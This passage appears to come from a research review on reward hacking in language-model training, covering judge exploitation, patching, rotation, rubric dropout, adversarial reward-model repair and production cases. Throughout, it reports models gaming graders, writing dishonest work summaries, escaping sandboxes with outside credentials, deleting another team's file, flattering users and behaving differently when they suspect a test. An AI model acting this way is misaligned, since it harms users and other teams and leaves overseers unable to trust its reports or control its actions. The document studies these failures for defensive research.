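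The policy wrote fake system messages more often, but it exploited the empty claim first. A second run with a different random seed gave the same result. In four runs with the opposite arrangement, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate, because it wrote that pattern 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and the policy wrote it most often in only 2.

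Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, use of a pattern rose sharply after training had rewarded it 234 to 804 times. Halving the exposure therefore about doubled the number of steps before exploitation.

### Why hard problems make exploitation likelier

In the main runs, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. Seven pairs showed exploitation only in the run with hard problems, and no pair showed it only in the run with easy problems.

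GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. These rates give weights of about 1.8 for hard problems and 0.7 for easy ones, so a successful exploit changes the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

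To be reinforced, a pattern must also win the judge's acceptance more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time is far above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones, so training discourages it there. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

### What happened when researchers blocked a pattern

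Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate instead of the one the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited its original pattern again. A developer who examines only the judge could likewise spend effort on an error that the policy was not going to use.

In the other two runs, described earlier, blocking the exploited pattern led to another taking its place after only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these runs. In the other, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern, barely more than the 26% of the policy's answers it accepted overall, so the policy had little to gain from using it.

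The policy sometimes switched exploits even when the judge had not been patched. In six runs, a second pattern became common after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once an exploit accounts for most of the answers in a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other answers have to beat. Another pattern can then overtake it only if the judge accepts that pattern more often and the policy still produces it.

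These experiments used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, 300 training steps and patterns the researchers had planted. Planting may have made the delays unusually short, because planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and so gave the policy many alternatives. The researchers' fitted curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 281/x^1.03, where x is the exposure. The table applies this curve to two invented sets of patterns, with training restarted from the same policy after each patch.

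| Exposures of the three leading patterns | No patch | First pattern blocked | First two blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 and 6 | Step 33 | Step 38 | Step 44 |
| 8, 4 and 2 | Step 33 | Step 67 | Step 138 |

Each patch delays exploitation for longer when alternative exploits are much rarer, as they may be in ordinary training. Four runs in which planted patterns were blocked cannot show whether alternatives are typically that rare.

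Some patches have worked for longer. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a test environment for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the LLM judge to accept bad work. The exploitation did not return in follow-up experiments that added a general check on style. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that lenient grading of invalid tool calls contributed to repeated collapses in an agent's reward. After the developers introduced stricter checks, shorter attempts and zero reward for malformed calls, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They made these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

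### Random rotation as a form of averaging

A developer can also vary the evaluator from the start, before any exploit appears. Suppose training draws one of J evaluators at random for each output y. The expected score is

(1/J) Σ r_j(y)

This is the ensemble's mean score. In a basic reinforcement learning update, the policy changes in proportion to the reward, so the expected update is also the same as under averaging. The individual scores are noisier because they vary around the mean by the disagreement between members, the quantity D in the variance formula given earlier.

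Rotation needs one evaluator call per output instead of J, but the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing. It does not remove errors that all the evaluators share. The simulated judges in the previous section made random errors, but rotation randomizes only the choice of evaluator, so each evaluator keeps its systematic errors.

Suppose one of four judges accepts a certain exploit 80% of the time and the other three never do. Rotation reduces the average false-positive rate to 20% and the exposure to a quarter. The outcome then depends on the policy's other answers:

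- If the judges accept 40% of them, the exploit does worse than average and training discourages it.
- If they accept only 10%, the exploit still pays, and by the timing curve above it takes off about four times later.

If all four judges accept the exploit 80% of the time, rotation changes nothing.

Drawing one judge at random is not equivalent to averaging the judges' scores when the algorithm normalizes rewards. In one example, a group of eight answers contains one exploit, four good answers and three bad ones. Judge A accepts only the exploit, and judge B accepts only the four good answers. The table compares the GRPO weights from drawing one judge for the whole group, averaged over the two possible draws, with the weights from averaging the judges' scores before normalizing.

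| Answer | One judge drawn for the group | Scores averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit | +0.77 | +0.72 |
| Each good answer | +0.29 | +0.72 |
| Each bad answer | −0.64 | −1.21 |

Rotating the judges favours the exploit over each good answer, whereas averaging their scores treats them equally. Judge A accepts only the exploit, so GRPO gives it a large weight, as it does when an exploit is the only accepted answer to a hard problem. Drawing a separate judge for each answer avoids this, but a lenient judge's extra points then go to only some answers in the group, so subtracting the group's mean no longer removes them.

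If judges rotate by phase and each gives all the rewards for several hundred steps, the policy has time to learn one judge's errors before the next takes over. It may then unlearn them, but it can learn the second judge's errors instead. If the phases are much shorter than the time an exploit needs to become common, rotation should behave more like choosing judges at random.

Rotation also cannot reproduce an ensemble's minimum score, because computing the minimum requires scores from all the evaluators. An output that fools only one of three evaluators gets a high score in a third of draws under rotation, but its minimum score is always low.

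In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe AgentTune, a training library that can pick the judge's prompt at random on each call so that the policy cannot adapt to one fixed wording. They present this as a built-in defence but report no controlled comparison of training with and without it. The policy could still exploit errors that the judge makes under every prompt.

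### Dropping rubric criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on the criteria within a rubric. At each training step, they removed a random share of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the method needed no extra ones.

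Qwen3 policies of three sizes were trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' answers to separate benchmark questions, using the benchmarks' rubrics. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, from step 400 to 600.

| Questions and policy size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
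|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak. On science questions, the largest policy's score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and had fallen by 21.5 points by step 600. With half of the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and had fallen by 16.4 points by the same step. The advantage of dropout persisted when the researchers extended the 8B policies' runs to two full passes through the training data, but dropout had not prevented the initial decline.

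Yang and colleagues also showed mathematically why the benefit is hard to explain. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies an answer's expected advantage over its group by 1 − f. This affects all answers equally, so the reward favours the same answers as before. What changes is the noise, whose variance is

f(1 − f) Σ c_k²

where c_k is the number of points by which the answer beats the group's average on criterion k. Suppose two answers are each 3 points above average. One gains all 3 on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of three criteria. At f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 1.5, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The extra noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The researchers regard this as a motivation for the method, not an established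 explanation.

Dropout seems to have done more than slow training as a whole, since it barely changed the training judge's own scores and gave better answers at the same level of exploitation. When the training judge was wrongly crediting 35% of criteria on science questions, the gold score was 52.5 with half of the criteria dropped and 50.8 without dropout. Late in training, the policies without dropout also filled their answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

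Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words, which creates the same problem as shared errors in an ensemble. If three criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped similar criteria as a block, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size.

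The best dropout rate varied with the subject and the size of the policy, and dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score (27.7) than dropping none. Developers would need a good held-out evaluator to choose the rate. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Retraining tries to correct the evaluator's judgement, which patches and rotation leave unchanged. The developer collects preferences on the policy's latest outputs, trains a new reward model on them and continues training the policy with that model. The new reward model's training data then includes the kind of output that the old one overrated.

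Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining the reward models, using a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold evaluator of 7 billion parameters labelled new pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at these distances under every method they compared for reusing preference data, provided each round restarted from the original policy.

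Combining the preference data from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's data also helped considerably. Because this kept the amount of data the same in every round, the improvement did not come only from having more labels. Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models in an ensemble. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the reward models was no better than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, taking either the mean or the minimum score came close to the results from combining all the data.

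Restarting the policy each round was very important, because a policy carried over from the previous round did not recover after over-optimizing in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. A developer who retrains the evaluator may therefore also have to discard some of the policy's progress.

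Retraining in rounds can also be too slow. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator began producing outputs that its fixed reward model scored highly regardless of quality within only a few hundred updates. *CoRe* therefore refits the reward model continually on the generator's current samples. *Cooper* (2025) likewise trains the policy and the reward model together, and reports less exploitation than with a fixed reward model. However, it relies on another language model to help update the reward model, and errors from that language model could enter the reward.

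### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Instead of waiting for the policy to find an error, a developer can train an adversary to look for one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, gave their adversary the reward

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is a weight of around 10. The adversary earns this only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. It therefore learns to write answers that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

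The method found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human evaluators confirmed that 79% to 100% of the examples were real errors. The researchers then paired about 1,000 such answers with better ordinary answers and added the pairs to the training data of their own 8-billion-parameter reward models. After two rounds, the same attack no longer succeeded.

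Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the experiment with a gold evaluator, their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that their scores declined later and less. Two rounds took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

The adversary's reward discourages it from exploiting errors that both models share. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 with the first model and −2 with the second gets a reward of 21.5, while an answer that fools both models and scores 3 with each gets −27. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like an ensemble, can miss errors common to all the reward models.

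These results help explain why disagreement is only sometimes a useful warning. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on the adversary's answers. Searching for strong disagreement can therefore uncover bad outputs even if mild disagreement is almost uninformative.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also train an adversary, but they use its outputs to teach a separate auditor to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that some exploits produce similar activity in the reward model.

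### Repairing the policy and reward model together

Fixing a reward model does not undo what the policy has already learned from it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety method that repairs both. The team used one language model to write deceptive requests for harmful help, each with a harmful reply and a safe one. They then tested a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model on these requests.

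The failures fall into three kinds. The reward model alone can fail by scoring a harmful reply too highly, or the policy alone can fail by writing a harmful reply that the reward model scores low. In a joint failure, the policy writes a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, so training would reinforce it. The search concentrates on the types of request that have worked before.

Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model, then used it to train the policy. They compared the result with that of the same two-stage repair on a general safety dataset.

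| Measure | Before repair | General safety data | *ARES* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, StrongReject test | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe replies, HarmBench test | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

*ARES* used about 4,000 examples, compared with 10,800 in the general dataset, so examples aimed at this system's own failures were more efficient. Repairing the reward model also seems to have helped. Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 examples, led to safe replies to 86% of HarmBench requests. Repairing both the reward model and the policy raised this to 91% with only 2,000 examples.

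A second search of the repaired system succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and Liang and colleagues expect that eliminating these failures would make the policy refuse many more harmless requests. The search covered only single text requests built from a fixed set of components, so the low figure does not rule out other kinds of failure. The experiment also did not test whether further optimizing the policy would expose errors that the search had missed.

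### Whether repeated repairs run out of errors

The falling success rates in these studies show that one method of attack is finding fewer errors, but a different attacker might still find many. Repeated patching in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 76% to 0% on one benchmark, but only from 39% to 17% on another.

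Repeatedly patching the wording of a rule can fail to eliminate its loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that look for loopholes in simulated rules, including rules about drug patents and credit cards. The researchers patched loopholes as the models found them, over 100 iterations. Scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding new, increasingly subtle loopholes. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so the model could obey the new wording and continue much as before.

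Partly repairing an evaluator can still improve training. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical tasks and rubrics. For each task, the model also wrote a useless answer designed to satisfy the rubric and an honest answer written without seeing it. If the honest answer did not outscore the useless one by a clear margin, the model revised the task and rubric, and it kept a revision only if the useless answer's relative score fell.

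Almost 99% of the original task-and-rubric pairs failed this test. The researchers stopped after two repairs and used every task in training, including those whose rubrics the adversary could still beat. Adding the adversary to a system that already updated its tasks and rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points.

The results of repeated retraining also depend on who labels the new outputs. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold evaluator was correct by definition, so each round brought the reward model closer to true quality. Human annotators and LLM judges make mistakes, and retraining can correct only the reward model errors they notice. If an exploit fools them too, the new labels train the reward model to prefer it.

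In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a better-hidden form of exploitation. The reward model and its labellers would then agree more closely after every round, as they would if retraining were working.

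## What developers report from production training

Well-hidden exploitation is harder to study in production models than in experiments. Developers have no gold evaluator for most of what users ask. They also change many parts of training at once and seldom train a second version without the change they want to assess. Their accounts can show that a failure occurred and which checks detected it, but rarely how much a particular defence helped.

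### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a ChatGPT update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable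 answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. To see how that can happen, suppose in a hypothetical case that a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one, and that each of two changes narrows the gap by 0.3. With either change alone, flattery still scores 0.2 points lower and training discourages it, but with both it scores 0.1 points higher and training encourages it. Adding an evaluator dilutes the existing evaluators' penalties as well as their errors.

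OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some disliked the change in tone and style, or felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

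The A/B test was not used as a reward in training, but it was a poor held-out evaluator because it included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. A policy that had learned to please users would do well on both the training reward and the test. The experts judged the model differently and came closest to noticing the problem, although they did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

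The episode supports using checks that differ in kind from the reward, but it is a single case that OpenAI analysed after the update had gone wrong. Experts may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI gives no figures on this. It also does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so its explanation of the cause is still an informed guess.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving expert testing more weight and to blocking releases over deception, personality or similar problems, even when A/B tests look good. These steps let held-out checks stop a release but do not change the reward. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

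### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

A later case shows more directly how an evaluator's bias enters a policy. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select and that was trained with its own reward signal.

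Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. The researchers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered about GPT-4o, because the comparison holds the task and the evaluator constant. It doesn't establish that the words themselves raised the score, since an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. The 76.2% figure also shows the direction of the preference but not its size.

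The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes even more likely to produce the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

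OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with that personality. Outputs reused as training data can therefore carry a faulty evaluator's error into the next model. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid the creatures.

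OpenAI noticed the habit through user complaints and employees' reports, not a falling test score. The company included goblins in its first count of verbal tics only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be counted. An equally small preference for, say, overconfident wording would be much harder to find because no single word identifies it.

### Code review after CriticGPT

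OpenAI's automated code reviewer is the nearest production successor to CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a critic that can search a whole codebase and run code, whereas most earlier attempts showed the model little more than the lines that had changed. OpenAI trained it to review code as part of training two of its coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz and colleagues don't specify the reward, but they wanted the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment as

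P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug now saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the fix saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. If the fix saves 2 minutes, as with a typo, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

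Trębacz and colleagues say that evaluators that give reward need the opposite balance. They should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if this makes them somewhat over-sensitive. These evaluators can also use extra information about the task, which a reviewer of real-world code often lacks. But the researchers warn that a model trained too hard against such checks may write overcautious or stylised code, which would be harder to review.

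For these reasons, they treat the reviewer that developers use and the checks that supply reward as separate systems. Nothing in their account indicates that they used the released reviewer to reward the code-writing model. The reviewer's record is therefore evidence about how well critiques help people, but it doesn't show whether training against a critic produces better code.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, as well as every pull request within OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code generated entirely by Codex.

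These rates measure how useful the comments seemed to code authors, who may ignore a real bug or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer. They don't cover bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but there was no comparison group, so the drop could equally be due to newer models writing better code.

Missed bugs are a particular concern because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code and may overlook its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex's code with its results on people's code, and consider it similarly effective on both. The lower rate of 46% could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at reviewing its own model's work, or that this work contains fewer serious bugs. In a separate test, cutting the reviewer's computing budget reduced its bug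 detection rate faster on Codex's code than on people's code. That test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal errors that both the reviewer and people miss.

### Policies that recognise a test

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe checks on the trained policy. Anthropic's April 2026 system card separately covers monitoring the model's behaviour during training, which can catch an exploit while it is being rewarded, and reward hacking evaluations, which can show whether the behaviour persists in the finished model.

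Both depend on the model behaving normally when a developer is checking it. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June system card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed hidden signs that the model knew about the grading. Anthropic classed 6% as actively exploitative. The card also covers a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, against 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to report it, which suggests that some of the remaining dishonesty is subtler.

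Anthropic's results for later models show a similar improvement on a different test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

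But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of tasks it thinks are real and 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 10% of the tests, its measured rate is 18.2%. If it suspects 60%, the measured rate falls to 9.2%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Nothing published shows how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1%, if any, is due to the models suspecting more of the tests.

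OpenAI has developed a test for a related problem, a model's general tendency to please whatever grades it. The researchers train the model on documents that give it a false belief, for example that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code. If the model then writes loops that way, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore make the grader's supposed preference conflict with that of the user or OpenAI's leadership, and observe which one the model follows. A model that follows the grader is a greater worry than one with a single bad habit, because it would still have a reason to find other exploits after one was blocked.

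### Cheating rates across current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests and provides an outside comparison. The tracker includes a reward hacking benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

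| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

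Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

Even the lowest rate is not negligible. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that cheated independently at 0.8% of such chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while mentioning in their reasoning that they were told not to. Measured rates may also be too low.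 The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its estimates as lower bounds because the LLM monitor that looks for cheating can miss cases.

The tracker cannot show which defence reduced cheating, because it compares finished models that differ in nearly every way. OpenAI's models could score low because of better evaluators, training environments with fewer loopholes, penalties for detected cheating or different training data. Comparing models from one developer helps only a little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic may have changed any of these factors between the two. Some of the cheating may not come from training rewards, since an agent can delete another team's file through carelessness.

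Gray Swan keeps its benchmark's test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the benchmark a held-out evaluator for the whole industry. However, Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, who can still choose between versions of a model by their scores on similar tests.
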